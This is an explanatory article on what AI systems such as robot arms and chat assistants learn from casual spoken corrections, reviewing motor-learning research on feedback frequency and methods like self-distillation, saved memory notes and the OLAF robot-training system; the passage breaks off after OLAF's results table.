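# What casual spoken corrections teach an AI system

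## What could an AI system learn from a spoken correction?

A correction is a remark someone makes during or after an action to say that it was wrong or how to change it. People make such remarks to robots and chat assistants in passing, such as "no, a bit to the left" or "I said yes or no only". The remark often fixes the current action, but it is harder to tell what the system has learned from it. The system may have learned a goal that it now applies in other situations, or a habit that it applies in only one kind of situation. It may also have learned nothing, in which case the person will have to repeat the correction next time.

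Research on this question comes from robotics, language models and the older study of human coaching. Much of the AI research uses typed text, a simulated person or feedback written by another model instead of real speech, so it is somewhat uncertain how well its results apply to spoken corrections.

For example, a robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee from a kitchen counter to a desk when it tilts the mug. A person says "keep it upright", and the robot levels the mug. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which a robot carries a mug at an angle that will spill the coffee, but the person pushes the arm instead of speaking.

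### What changes when a system learns

An AI system's policy is the part that maps what it observes to what it does or says. *Definitions*, the glossary to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a policy as a rule for choosing an action in a given state, expressed as a probability for each possible action. For the robot, the state includes the camera picture and the position of its joints, and the action is the next small movement. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the text that comes next.

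A remark can affect the policy through its context or its weights. The context is the text and other input available to the model when it acts. "Keep it upright" enters the context as soon as somebody says it, and the movement can change at once. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how input turns into output. Talking to a model does not by itself change its weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes them, and its effect remains after the context is cleared.

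*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organised around this difference. In its example, telling a model that step 3 of a calculation has an error changes that attempt but not the model, whereas a judgement that one answer is better than another, if used in training, affects every later conversation. The survey also includes an intermediate case, in which a system saves the remark to a file and puts it back into the context later. This looks like learning from the outside, but the policy does not change.

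In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, a number for how desirable the action or its result was, and training shifts the weights towards behaviour that brings more total reward. A programmer can write the reward by hand, for example by subtracting ten points for a spill. When nobody can write a good one, developers often train a reward model, which scores outputs as a human or expert would. Roboticists often express the reward as a sum of measurable features, such as a mug's tilt and its height above the table, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much it counts. Losey and colleagues assume that the person knows these coefficients and the robot does not, so each correction is evidence about them.

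Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, by pulling the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each possible action, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages the results, counting each action as often as the teacher would choose it:

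$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P is the teacher and Q the student. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and large when the student gives a very low probability to something the teacher does often. In an invented example, the robot holds the mug level nine times in ten with "keep it upright" in its context, and three times in ten without it. The divergence is then about 0.79 (in natural logarithms). If training raises the rate without the remark to eight in ten, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

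In this example, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the remark. This is self-distillation, which *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes from ordinary distillation because the teacher and student differ only in their context. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a teacher with access to "privileged context". In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) refer more plainly to "baking in" the feedback.

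A small divergence shows agreement only in the scenes compared. If all of those scenes had the same mug on the same counter, several quite different lessons could each produce a divergence near zero.

### How a correction differs from other feedback

"Keep it upright" is a correction because the mug was already tilting when the person in the kitchen said it. It is phrased as an instruction, and would have been one if the person had said it before the robot lifted anything. The person could also have given an instruction such as "Bring me the coffee", rated the result "two out of five" after the mug arrived, or demonstrated the task by taking hold of the robot's arm and carrying the mug across the room with it.

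Surveys classify spoken corrections differently. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, group verbal corrections with instructions and demonstrations, as feedback that communicates a desired behaviour. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) groups corrections with ratings as feedback and treats instructions as a separate category. Both choices are reasonable, since a correction signals a mistake, as a low rating does, and usually indicates what to do instead, as an instruction does.

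A useful mark of a correction is that it responds to a fault. Metz and colleagues call corrections relative, because they compare one behaviour with another, and observed, because they concern something the agent did. A demonstration, by contrast, can stand on its own and show a case that has never come up. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to a given stretch of imperfect behaviour that improves that behaviour. The changed behaviour need not be the best possible, or even good. For example, carrying a mug level but far too fast still satisfies "keep it upright".

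An AI system could also learn from a person's decision to speak and from when they make it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) study physical corrections in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. They point out that most earlier work converts a correction into a new demonstration or into a preference for the new movement over the old one. Either conversion discards information about when the person stepped in. Somebody who speaks as soon as a cup starts to tilt probably has a stricter standard than somebody who waits until the coffee reaches the rim.

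### What casual speech leaves out

The correction "Keep it upright" makes sense only in context, because the listener has to know what "it" refers to. Linguists call this kind of remark a third position repair. One speaker asks for something, the hearer responds wrongly, and the first speaker corrects the misunderstanding. In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) collected typed exchanges of this form between people and a simulated robot that moves blocks. They treat the instruction, the wrong response and the repair as one unit, because the repair is incomplete without the other two. A system that stored only the words "the one to the right" would have no record of which block was meant or what the robot got wrong.

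Speech also arrives late. By the time the person has noticed the tilt and finished the sentence, the arm may already be lowering the mug to the desk, and a learner that applies the remark to whatever the arm is doing at that moment will treat the lowering as the mistake. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, assumes that the delay varies at random, depending on people's concentration and on how complicated the scene is. Feedback can also come early. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a person who reacts just before a robot hits an obstacle, so the feedback is about something that hasn't happened yet.

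The most troublesome omission is scope, meaning when the correction applies. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", an example from Stephan and colleagues, specifies the occasion, but "Keep it upright" does not. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, call remarks such as "no, gently" partial corrections, because the teacher leaves out the feature of the situation that calls for gentleness. If a robot has just handled a red square and the teacher says "no, do it quickly", the rule may apply to red things, to square things, or only to things that are both, and the robot cannot tell which from a single correction.

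The proposed learner therefore keeps a running count of the evidence for and against each candidate rule. A correction that fits a rule counts for it, and a "yes" from the teacher after an action that broke the rule counts against it. The strength of the learner's belief in a rule is the share of the evidence that favours it. The learner needs later situations in which the rules disagree to tell them apart, because repeating the same remark over the same red square would add evidence for all three at once.

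### Five lessons that fit the same remark

For the mug, the candidates differ in more than which objects they cover. At least these five would account for what the robot did when the person spoke:

1. Change this movement. The robot levels the mug now and keeps nothing.
2. Do so whenever the scene looks like this. The sight of this mug on this counter becomes a trigger for a level wrist.
3. Keep full containers upright. The lesson covers saucepans and buckets, and leaves empty mugs alone.
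4. Avoid spills. Holding the mug level is one means among several.
5. Do what the voice says. The robot has learned something about speech and nothing about coffee.

Losey and colleagues write that robots typically treat a push as affecting only the current movement. The arm gives way, and when the person lets go, the robot returns to its original path. They object that people usually push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make the same objection and extend it to other human behaviour, including language. On their account, a person who corrects a robot has chosen that correction from a set of options, including silence, and the robot should infer which rewards would have made the choice sensible.

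This method is good, but it does not settle which hypothesis is right here. A person who wants full containers kept upright would say "keep it upright", and so would a person who wants no spills. Both hypotheses predict the remark about equally well, so hearing it hardly changes their relative probability. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on how probable it considered each one beforehand. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may well start with a high probability that people mind spilt coffee, but a policy trained only on arm movements has no obvious source for such a prior.

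*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relies on that kind of background knowledge. A robot could take its example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", to concern one laptop or all electronics, and it uses a language model to choose how broadly to interpret the correction. The broader reading is not always right, since someone photographing the mug may want it level only for the next ten seconds and have no preference about saucepans. Still, in an ordinary kitchen "avoid spills" is the most likely intention. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) regard it as an open problem whether a policy can retain what a correction expresses and generalise it to other situations.

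### Four tests that tell the lessons apart

An experimenter can test whether a robot still needs a correction by having it carry the same mug along the same route on a later day, with no feedback. Researchers who study human coaching call this a retention test. If the mug tilts again, the earlier good performance showed dependence on the corrections. If the mug stays level, the explanation may be internalisation, a change in the weights that lets the system do without the correction. The experimenter has to delete any stored notes first, because a note saying "keep it upright" would put the correction back into the context.

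**Changing the situation** gives a transfer test, which examines a practised skill in a situation that nobody practised. The choice of situation matters most. Stephan and colleagues sort cases into those where the feedback applies, those that merely resemble them, and those that are unrelated. In the mug example, the feedback applies to a full saucepan in another kitchen, but the same mug when empty only resembles such a case. A dripping sponge above a laptop is also useful, since a sponge has no upright position but can still make a mess. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a similar test in which real people correct a robot as it places a cup upright on a table, then watch it place a box upright on a shelf.

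Researchers can test whether the robot still needs the correction by saying "keep it upright" again after training and comparing the result with the silent runs. If the weights fully encode the lesson, hearing the correction again will not improve performance. A large improvement means that the policy still depends on the words. No improvement is ambiguous, because the robot may have stopped responding to speech.

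Giving a robot a wrong correction, such as "tip it further" while it carries a full mug, shows whether the robot responds to what was said or only to the fact that someone spoke. *RoboThink* (2026) includes a similar check, which compares how a policy's planned movement changes under a piece of feedback and under its opposite. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats every correction as a hypothesis until observation confirms or contradicts it, so a robot using this approach would look into the mug before tipping it.

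In their pure form, the lessons predict the following:

| Lesson | Correction removed | Situation changed, nobody speaks | Correction brought back | "Tip it further" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change this movement | Mug tilts again | Nothing carries over | Mug levels, as it did the first time | Tips the mug this once |
| Do so whenever the scene looks like this | Mug stays level | Holds the empty mug level, tilts the saucepan | No change | Stays level if the habit outweighs the words |
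| Keep full containers upright | Mug stays level | Holds the saucepan level, ignores the sponge | No change | Stays level |
| Avoid spills | Mug stays level | Holds the saucepan level, keeps the sponge away from the laptop | No change | Stays level as long as tipping would spill |
| Do what the voice says | Mug tilts again | Nothing carries over | Mug levels more readily than before training | Tips the mug and spills |

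The lessons "change this movement" and "do what the voice says" are hard to tell apart because a robot that has learned either one will fail when nobody is speaking. Only a comparison with the robot's behaviour before training can distinguish them, because a robot that has learned to follow the voice will also respond more readily to other remarks. "Keep full containers upright" and "avoid spills" call for the same action with almost every mug in the house, but not with a mug that has a chipped rim and is filled past the chip. That mug spills when held upright, so the person's original words would be the wrong correction. A robot that had learned to avoid spills would lean the mug away from the chip.

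## Does frequent coaching make people dependent on the coach?

A coach who points out every mistake may improve a learner's performance during practice but leave them worse at the task afterwards. Psychologists who study movement call this claim the guidance hypothesis. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed it in 1984 in a review of experiments on feedback, and textbooks now teach it as a basic principle of coaching. The evidence for it is weaker than its textbook status suggests. Most of that evidence also comes from people who received a score or a measurement, and only a little from people whose coach talked to them.

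Suppose a trainee waiter is learning to carry a full mug across a café, and a colleague says "it's tilting" whenever the mug isn't level. The guidance hypothesis makes three assumptions about this kind of feedback, which *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) sets out in general terms. The first is that the waiter comes to rely on the colleague and does badly when the colleague goes home. The second is that the waiter neglects other sources of the same information, such as the weight of the mug and the angle of the wrist. The third is that the waiter keeps making unnecessary adjustments because the colleague mentions even tiny tilts.

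These assumptions lead to different predictions. A waiter who simply relies on the colleague should recover as soon as the colleague comes back. A waiter who has neglected their own senses should be poor at judging whether the mug is level, and a waiter who over-corrects should carry it differently on every trip. Researchers have partly tested each prediction, and the results are not very consistent with each other.

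### Why researchers test people later

Performance during practice is not enough to show whether frequent coaching makes people dependent on the coach. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) explain in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* that feedback, encouragement, tiredness and boredom all affect how well somebody does at the time, and that these effects can vanish after a rest. They use the word "learning" only for changes that last. Learning theorists had distinguished learning from performance by the 1950s, but Schmidt and Bjork think later researchers forgot the distinction because they modelled the mind on a digital computer, which has no obvious counterpart to it.

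A retention test separates lasting learning from temporary effects if all the groups take it under the same conditions and after a long enough rest. A test after ten minutes may still reflect tiredness or a recently heard correction, so researchers now generally wait about a day.

How well people do in practice can be a poor guide to how much they will remember. In an experiment by Landauer and Bjork (1978), which Schmidt and Bjork describe, people learned invented names and took three tests on each during the session. When the three tests came one straight after another, people got about 95% right in practice and 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items separated the tests, they got 43% right in practice and 41% later. A teacher who watched only the practice would have picked the worse schedule. The learners might have picked it too. In a study of keyboard training by Baddeley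 and Longman (1978), trainees learned least from the schedules they liked best.

Neither of those experiments varied the amount of feedback, but they explain why a coach could give too much for years without noticing, because coaches rarely see how a pupil performs alone a week after the lesson.

### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Few of the experiments that Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed had tested people later without feedback. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes two that did, in which people practised a simple positioning movement. Those who were told their error after one attempt in ten did better on a later day than those who were told after every attempt. However, everyone received ten pieces of feedback in total, so the people with infrequent feedback had made a hundred attempts and the others only ten. The extra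 practice could explain the whole result.

Schmidt and Shapiro, working for the US Army, ran a version without this flaw. They asked 48 students to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two of the groups made 102 attempts each. One learned its time after every attempt and the other after every third. Two days later, the group with less feedback had slightly smaller errors, but chance could easily have produced the difference. Schmidt and Shapiro called the trend encouraging, but the summary of their findings states that less frequent feedback gives superior retention, which this experiment did not establish.

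They had more success when they delayed the feedback. In another experiment, 72 students made 140 attempts at a similar movement and saw a graph of their times after every attempt, or after every five, ten or fifteen. During practice, the average error was 22 milliseconds for students who saw the graph every time and 52 for those who waited fifteen attempts. In a test two days later, with no graph, the order reversed, and the students who had waited longest were the most accurate. But this is only indirect evidence about frequency, since all the students eventually saw the result of every attempt.

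The best-known test is by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), who had people learn a pattern of movement with a lever. Some received feedback after every attempt. Others received it on half of their attempts overall, every time at first and then less often as practice went on (a "faded" schedule). According to Schmidt and Bjork, the two groups did about equally well in practice, but the faded-feedback group did better in later tests, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes.

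In *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer report that Winstein and Schmidt's work had 58 participants and showed a fairly large advantage for less feedback, 0.67 standard deviations. They also list the first of Winstein and Schmidt's experiments among those in which full feedback did no harm.

Some details of the experiment have changed slightly in retelling. *Motor Learning Fundamentals*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives the reduced schedule as 67% and reports that people with constant feedback did better in practice but worse in the test. Schmidt helped run the experiment, and he and Bjork give the figure as 50% and report no real difference in practice.

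Dependence does not easily explain the result of Winstein and Schmidt's third experiment, in which everyone got feedback after every attempt in the later test. People who had practised with constant feedback still did worse than people who had practised with faded feedback, even though the test conditions were the ones they were used to. If they had only come to depend on the feedback, its return should have restored their performance. It seems more likely that they had learned less during practice.

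The evidence on whether people neglect their own senses is thin. Hogan and Yanowitz (1978) asked some learners to guess their own error before hearing the true figure. In a later test without feedback, the guessers stayed accurate while the other learners became less accurate. But the guessers kept guessing during the test, which may itself have kept them alert. Schmidt and Shapiro repeated the experiment without that flaw. Ten minutes after practice, the students who had practised guessing were slightly less accurate than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

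### Scores, physical guidance and speech

These experiments mostly gave people a number, while a casual spoken correction usually contains more. Marschall and colleagues distinguish feedback that only reports a result ("Your movement time was 3.7 seconds") from feedback that states the error ("You moved one second too fast!") and feedback that also tells the learner what to do next time. They suspected that frequency would matter most when learners get only the result. If so, frequent spoken corrections would do less harm than experiments with scores suggest. But their suspicion was a guess about the literature, and they did not test it on speech.

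Physical guidance is at the other extreme, since it steers the movement itself. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) compared it with telling people their results. People practised moving to a target with one kind of help or the other, given either often or on a faded schedule, meaning less and less often. The group with frequent physical guidance did worst in the retention test. In the transfer test, the two groups with frequent help were the least accurate.

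This is good evidence that physically guiding someone through a movement is a poor way to teach it, but it applies less well to spoken corrections. When someone else steers a learner's hand, the learner has no error left to fix, but a learner who hears "a bit to the left" still has to work out which muscles to use and how far to move. The result for frequent scores is closer to what a talking coach does, although those learners received measurements rather than spoken comments.

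Schmidt and Bjork also cite Schooler and Anderson (1990), who studied people learning to program in LISP. People who got fewer feedback messages did worse during practice but better later. Programming is more like a chat assistant's work than moving a lever is, so this is some reason to think that the effect, if real, is not confined to movement. Older experiments on learning word pairs are less helpful. In several, cutting feedback heavily had almost no effect on an immediate test, but the experimenters let people practise until they reached a set standard and never tested them after a delay.

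### Pooling the experiments

Each experiment on this subject is small, so it is better to look at many together. A meta-analysis does this by converting each result to a common scale and averaging. The scale here is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. A positive value means that the group that got less feedback did better.

*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* is a preregistered study in the *Journal of Exercise, Movement, and Sport*. The researchers found 74 eligible articles. Most left out figures needed for the calculation, so the researchers asked the original authors for them and, where that failed, read values off the published graphs. They ended up with 37 usable studies and 1,145 participants. The advantage of reduced feedback was .21 in delayed tests and .06 in immediate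 ones. The guidance hypothesis predicts a larger advantage in delayed tests, but a gap at least this large would turn up about 47% of the time if the delay made no difference (*p* = .47).

A larger analysis, *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2022), covers 61 papers, 75 comparisons and 2,228 participants. It found no significant effect of reduced feedback on performance, whether measured during practice, immediately afterwards or after a delay, and the effect did not change significantly between those times. The two analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of experiments would be.

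The experiments were too small for either analysis to show that frequent feedback is harmless. *On the reproducibility of power analyses in motor behavior research* (McKay et al., 2023) estimates their average statistical power at 27%, with a lot of uncertainty. Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80% or more. To reach 80% for an effect of .21, an experiment would need more than 350 people in each of two groups. The 37 studies in the preregistered analysis had about 31 people each in total.

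Results from small experiments also tend to overestimate effects. If only large differences reach significance, and journals prefer significant results, too many published differences will be large. The 0.67 for Winstein and Schmidt is about three times the pooled figure, roughly what one would expect from a famous early result even if a modest effect is real.

In 2001, Marschall and colleagues had already raised doubts with a smaller analysis of 40 studies. They found the reversal only in laboratory tasks, after a lot of practice, and when people were fine-tuning a movement they already knew. McKay, Hussien and colleagues found no feature of the experiments that reliably predicted the size of the effect, but with such low statistical power, this does not rule out the pattern that Marschall and colleagues saw. Either way, the practical advice that a coach need not comment on every attempt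 holds up, because less feedback did no measurable harm to learning.

### Tasks where the answer changes

McKay's (2020) thesis, *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, describes a golf putting experiment that should be a good test of the guidance hypothesis, because a screen hid the result of each putt and people depended entirely on the experimenter to learn where the ball had stopped. They made 50 putts and were told the ball's position either every time or on a faded schedule covering half of the putts. The next day they putted without feedback, to the old target and to a more distant one. The published account, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020), reports results inconsistent with the hypothesis. It lists 56 participants and the thesis lists 72, but even 72 would be too few to detect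 an effect of .21.

Fujii and colleagues found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They taught 20 blindfolded volunteers an unusual way of reaching for a target, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone grew louder as the arm strayed further from the correct pattern. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice attempts, and ten heard it on every other attempt. In tests without the tone, immediately afterwards and the next day, the people who had heard it every time made smaller errors. The two groups were about equally consistent from one attempt to the next, which counts against the idea that constant feedback makes people over-correct.

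People could hardly have learned this without the tone, because they couldn't see the arm and the feel of a normal reach wouldn't have revealed the pattern the experimenters had in mind. Much casual correction also supplies information that the learner would struggle to find alone. For example, a new waiter can feel a mug tilting but can't feel that a regular customer wants the handle on the left. Frequent remarks probably do less harm when the learner has no other source for the information, although ten people per group is weak evidence for a general rule.

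Balance is different, because the body supplies plenty of its own information. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024), Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues had 60 young adults stand on a seesaw and keep it level. A screen showed them their position on all twelve practice attempts, two-thirds of them, one-third of them, or none, depending on their group. Only the people who saw it on two-thirds of their attempts improved between the first test and the later ones. Those who saw it every time got worse overnight.

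Marco-Ahulló and colleagues take this as support for the guidance hypothesis. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the groups did not differ significantly from one another at any test. The real finding is that they changed differently over time. Nobody improved at a sideways version of the task that they had not practised. The people who saw the screen on one attempt in three did not improve significantly either, so the best frequency for this task, if there is one, is fairly high.

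The type of feedback may also matter. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Ronsse and colleagues, who trained people with either visual or auditory feedback. The visual group showed greater activity in particular sensory areas, and some of it persisted after the feedback stopped. The auditory group showed reduced activity, which the researchers connected with less reliance on the feedback. This fits the results with the tone and the seesaw, but a continuously changing tone is very different from a spoken sentence.

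Some researchers think that complicated skills need more feedback than simple ones. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom-like movements on a ski simulator. *Augmented feedback for manual wheelchair propulsion technique training* found no significant difference between frequent and faded feedback when people learned another complicated skill, pushing a wheelchair, in a virtual-reality simulator. Singing pupils can now watch their pitch on a screen. Zhang (2026), in *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, reports moderate evidence that live displays help pupils immediately but make them dependent later. Zhang rates evidence as moderate when only one or two studies have measured a mechanism directly.

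### Coaches who speak only when it matters

People who correct others in passing usually speak up only when a mistake is bad enough to bother them. In a more deliberate version of this, which researchers call bandwidth feedback, the coach chooses a range of acceptable error and says nothing while the learner stays inside it.

Bandwidth feedback reduces the number of remarks more than it reduces the information, because, as Marschall and colleagues point out, learners can infer from silence that the attempt was good enough. They describe an experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995) in which people learned golf putting under several such rules. People who were told their error on every putt did best in practice, but the best results in the later tests came from those who were told only when they had missed the target distance by more than 10%.

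*Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski, 2013) is the study closest to ordinary coaching. Thirty boys of about eleven, all competitive acrobats, spent sixteen weeks learning a round-off into a tucked back somersault. After each attempt, half of them heard about every error and how to fix it, while the other half heard only about errors in a few key positions, such as the take-off and landing. The researchers chose these positions with help from 26 experienced coaches. Both groups knew that silence meant the attempt was correct.

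Judges then scored the boys as they performed without coaching. One day after training, the boys who had heard only about key errors led by 6% of the maximum score, and a week later by 7%. They improved a little during that week, while the other boys stayed about the same.

The coach told the boys aloud how to change, so the experiment does test spoken corrections. But it does not isolate the effect of frequency. The boys in the bandwidth group still got a lot of coaching, an average of 5.5 remarks per session of ten attempts against 7.9 for the others, and the remarks they missed were mostly about minor faults. They may have done better because they heard fewer remarks or because the coach told them only what mattered, and the second explanation seems at least as good.

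The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Sadowski and colleagues report a difference of more than three standard deviations, about fifteen times the pooled figure for delayed tests in the preregistered meta-analysis. A gap that large would mean that nearly every boy in one group outscored nearly every boy in the other, after training that differed by two or three remarks a session. The direction of the effect may well be right, but its size isn't a reliable guide to what other coaches could expect.

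### Letting the learner ask

A coach could also let the learner decide when to get advice. Janelle and colleagues tried this in 1997 with people throwing tennis balls with their weaker hand. Twelve people asked for advice whenever they wanted it, and each was matched with a partner who received advice at the same points without asking. The advice was a video of the throw, with the experimenter pointing out the worst fault and explaining how to fix it. In a later test, those who had chosen when to get advice threw more accurately and with better form than their partners.

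Many similar experiments followed, and the early results have not held up. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, combined 52 experiments in which learners controlled some part of their practice, from the timing of feedback to the colour of the equipment. The initial estimate of the benefit was .44 standard deviations. But only the published experiments showed a benefit, and correcting for the tendency to publish significant results reduced the estimate to about .11. They concluded that the benefit was small and indistinguishable from zero.

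The later *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous* (St. Germain et al., 2023) found no benefit from choosing when to receive feedback. *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning* found no significant difference in later tests when people chose how much physical guidance to have. There is still a sensible argument for letting learners ask for help, since someone who has just made an attempt may know whether they need it. In one experiment by Carter and colleagues (2014), learners benefited from choosing after an attempt but not from having to choose before it. Given the record of this literature, that result needs to be repeated in a much larger experiment before a coach relies on it.

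### Pupils who wait for a prompt

Special education teachers know a more obvious form of dependence, which they call prompt dependence. A prompt is a cue an adult gives to start an action, such as "turn on the tap" when a child is about to wash their hands. Some children learn to do every step when an adult prompts them, but wait at the basin when no prompt comes. The usual remedy is prompt fading, in which the adult gradually gives less help. The adult might replace a full instruction with a single word and later with a glance at the tap, or wait a few seconds longer each time so that the child has a chance to begin alone.

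Because a prompt comes before the action, the learner may never need to remember what comes next. By the time a coach corrects something, the learner has usually done some of that remembering, so frequent corrections probably carry less risk of dependence than frequent prompts. The difference shrinks when a coach corrects so quickly that the learner starts to pause and wait for the correction.

The systematic review *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* describes a controlled experiment by Gillespie (2003) on the frequency of feedback, though not of prompts, with children who might be especially likely to depend on an adult. Gillespie taught golf putting to 32 children with mild intellectual disabilities, aged about eleven, whom she randomly divided into two groups. An instructor told the children in one group their score, from zero to five, and let them see where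 the ball had stopped after every putt. The other group got this feedback only after every fifth putt. The children who heard every score did better during the 50 practice putts, but those who heard only every fifth score did better the next day and again a week later.

The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal, which appeared here with a person giving the feedback and a delay long enough to matter. But this is one small experiment, and the remark was only a score. A child who got a two knew the putt was poor but had to work out whether they had hit the ball too hard or in the wrong direction. A coach who says "hit it more softly" has already worked that out for the child, and very few experiments have tested whether hearing such advice every time makes the child worse at putting alone.

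## How does a correction change a robot or a chat assistant?

Engineers choose where a correction goes in an AI system. It can stay in the context, go into a saved note, change the policy's weights, or change a reward model later used to train the policy. This choice largely determines what remains of the correction after the conversation ends.

### Four places for a correction

The simplest way to use a correction is to leave it in the model's context. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, describes a robot that hears "that's not trash" while cleaning a table. The robot's model matches "that" to the object the robot is handling, then has the robot put it somewhere other than the bin. But if somebody clears the context, the robot may throw the same object away later.

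A system can also save the remark as a note, a feature usually called memory in chat assistants. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on earlier conversations as well as a list of saved facts about the user. Tayal and colleagues divide saved notes into raw logs, general rules and reusable skills. After a user says "I said yes or no only", a log would hold the whole exchange, a rule might read "answer in one word when the user asks for one", and a skill might be a short program that deletes everything after the first word.

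A note remains after the conversation ends, and a person can read it or delete it, which is much harder with a change in the weights. But it only helps if the system writes down the right lesson and finds it again at the right moment. Tayal and colleagues warn that a mistake in a note carries over to later sessions and that large collections are harder to search. Notes also go out of date, and attackers can plant false ones. The survey mentions MemBench (2025), which scores saved notes by how well a system uses them on later tasks. That seems like the right measure, since an accurate note doesn't always help with later tasks.

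Roboticists have tried notes too. Kwon and colleagues cite work on distilling general knowledge from language corrections and retrieving it for later tasks. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, give two reasons for changing a robot's weights instead. A note that reads "move to the left" doesn't help when the object is on the right, whereas training can tie the movement to what the camera saw. Training also makes the robot faster. Their small policy chose a movement in less than a tenth of a second, while a query to a large language model took one to five seconds. A better-worded note would fix the first problem, and faster models have reduced the second since 2023.

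A change in the weights needs no lookup and applies wherever the trained policy is used, which makes it the most durable of the four options. It is also the riskiest when one policy serves many people, because one user's correction can alter the answers everyone else gets.

The fourth option is to train a reward model, which scores answers, on the correction. A developer can turn "I said yes or no only" into a comparison in which the one-word answer is better than the long one, and train the reward model on thousands of such comparisons. The policy doesn't change until somebody uses the reward model to train it. The developer can also use the reward model to train other policies, though it may need updating as the policy changes.

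But a comparison leaves out most of what the person said. Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback, and preference training compresses it the most because it reduces a judgement to a single number. The reward model learns that the short answer was better, but it can learn only from other comparisons whether the user wanted a shorter answer, one that followed the stated format, or less lecturing about water.

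### Rewriting the robot's mistakes

Most robots that took verbal corrections before 2023 followed them without learning from them, so they made the same mistake again. Liu and colleagues built OLAF, a system that uses corrections to update the robot's weights. A robot policy usually learns by imitating recorded examples of the right movement, and a spoken correction doesn't provide one. Some older methods had a person take over and steer the arm, which requires special equipment and some skill. Others asked people to look at a recording and say what the arm should have done at each moment, which people do badly because they can't feel how the arm is responding. OLAF uses a language model, GPT-4, to decide what the arm should have done.

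In one example, a robot has to put a tin of tomato sauce in a basket, but its arm moves to the right, away from the tin. The user presses a stop button and tells the robot to move to its left. People take a second or two to notice a problem and react, so OLAF treats the last stretch before the stop as the mistake. It rewrites only that stretch and leaves the earlier part of the attempt unchanged.

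OLAF does the rewriting by sending GPT-4 the numerical positions of the gripper and the objects, the user's remark, and a short list of small movements. Each movement changes one thing, such as the gripper's height or the angle of the wrist. GPT-4 chooses the movement that best fits the remark, and OLAF adds it to what the robot actually did at each moment in the stretch. In the resulting invented recording, the arm begins to go left at about the point where it really went wrong. The policy then trains on these altered attempts and the original human demonstrations.

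The right movement may change within two seconds, so using one choice for the whole stretch is crude. But when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose separately for each moment, success on a task that involved putting a square nut on a rod rose only from 59.0% to 60.7%, and this took about fifteen times as many queries.

The main experiment used four simulated tasks. For each one, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on 50 human demonstrations, let it make 100 attempts while a person watched, and trained it again. They trained a comparison policy on the same attempts without the rewriting. They also tested how much the person's words mattered by giving GPT-4 a detailed remark that included a direction, a short one such as "Move closer to the cup", or no remark. The table gives the success rates in per cent and their averages across the four tasks.

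| Task | No rewriting | Rewriting, no remark | Rewriting, short remark | Rewriting, detailed remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a can | 73.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Threading | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| Square nut | 41.0 | 44.0 | 48.7 | 59.0 |
| Coffee machine | 16.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 63.8 |

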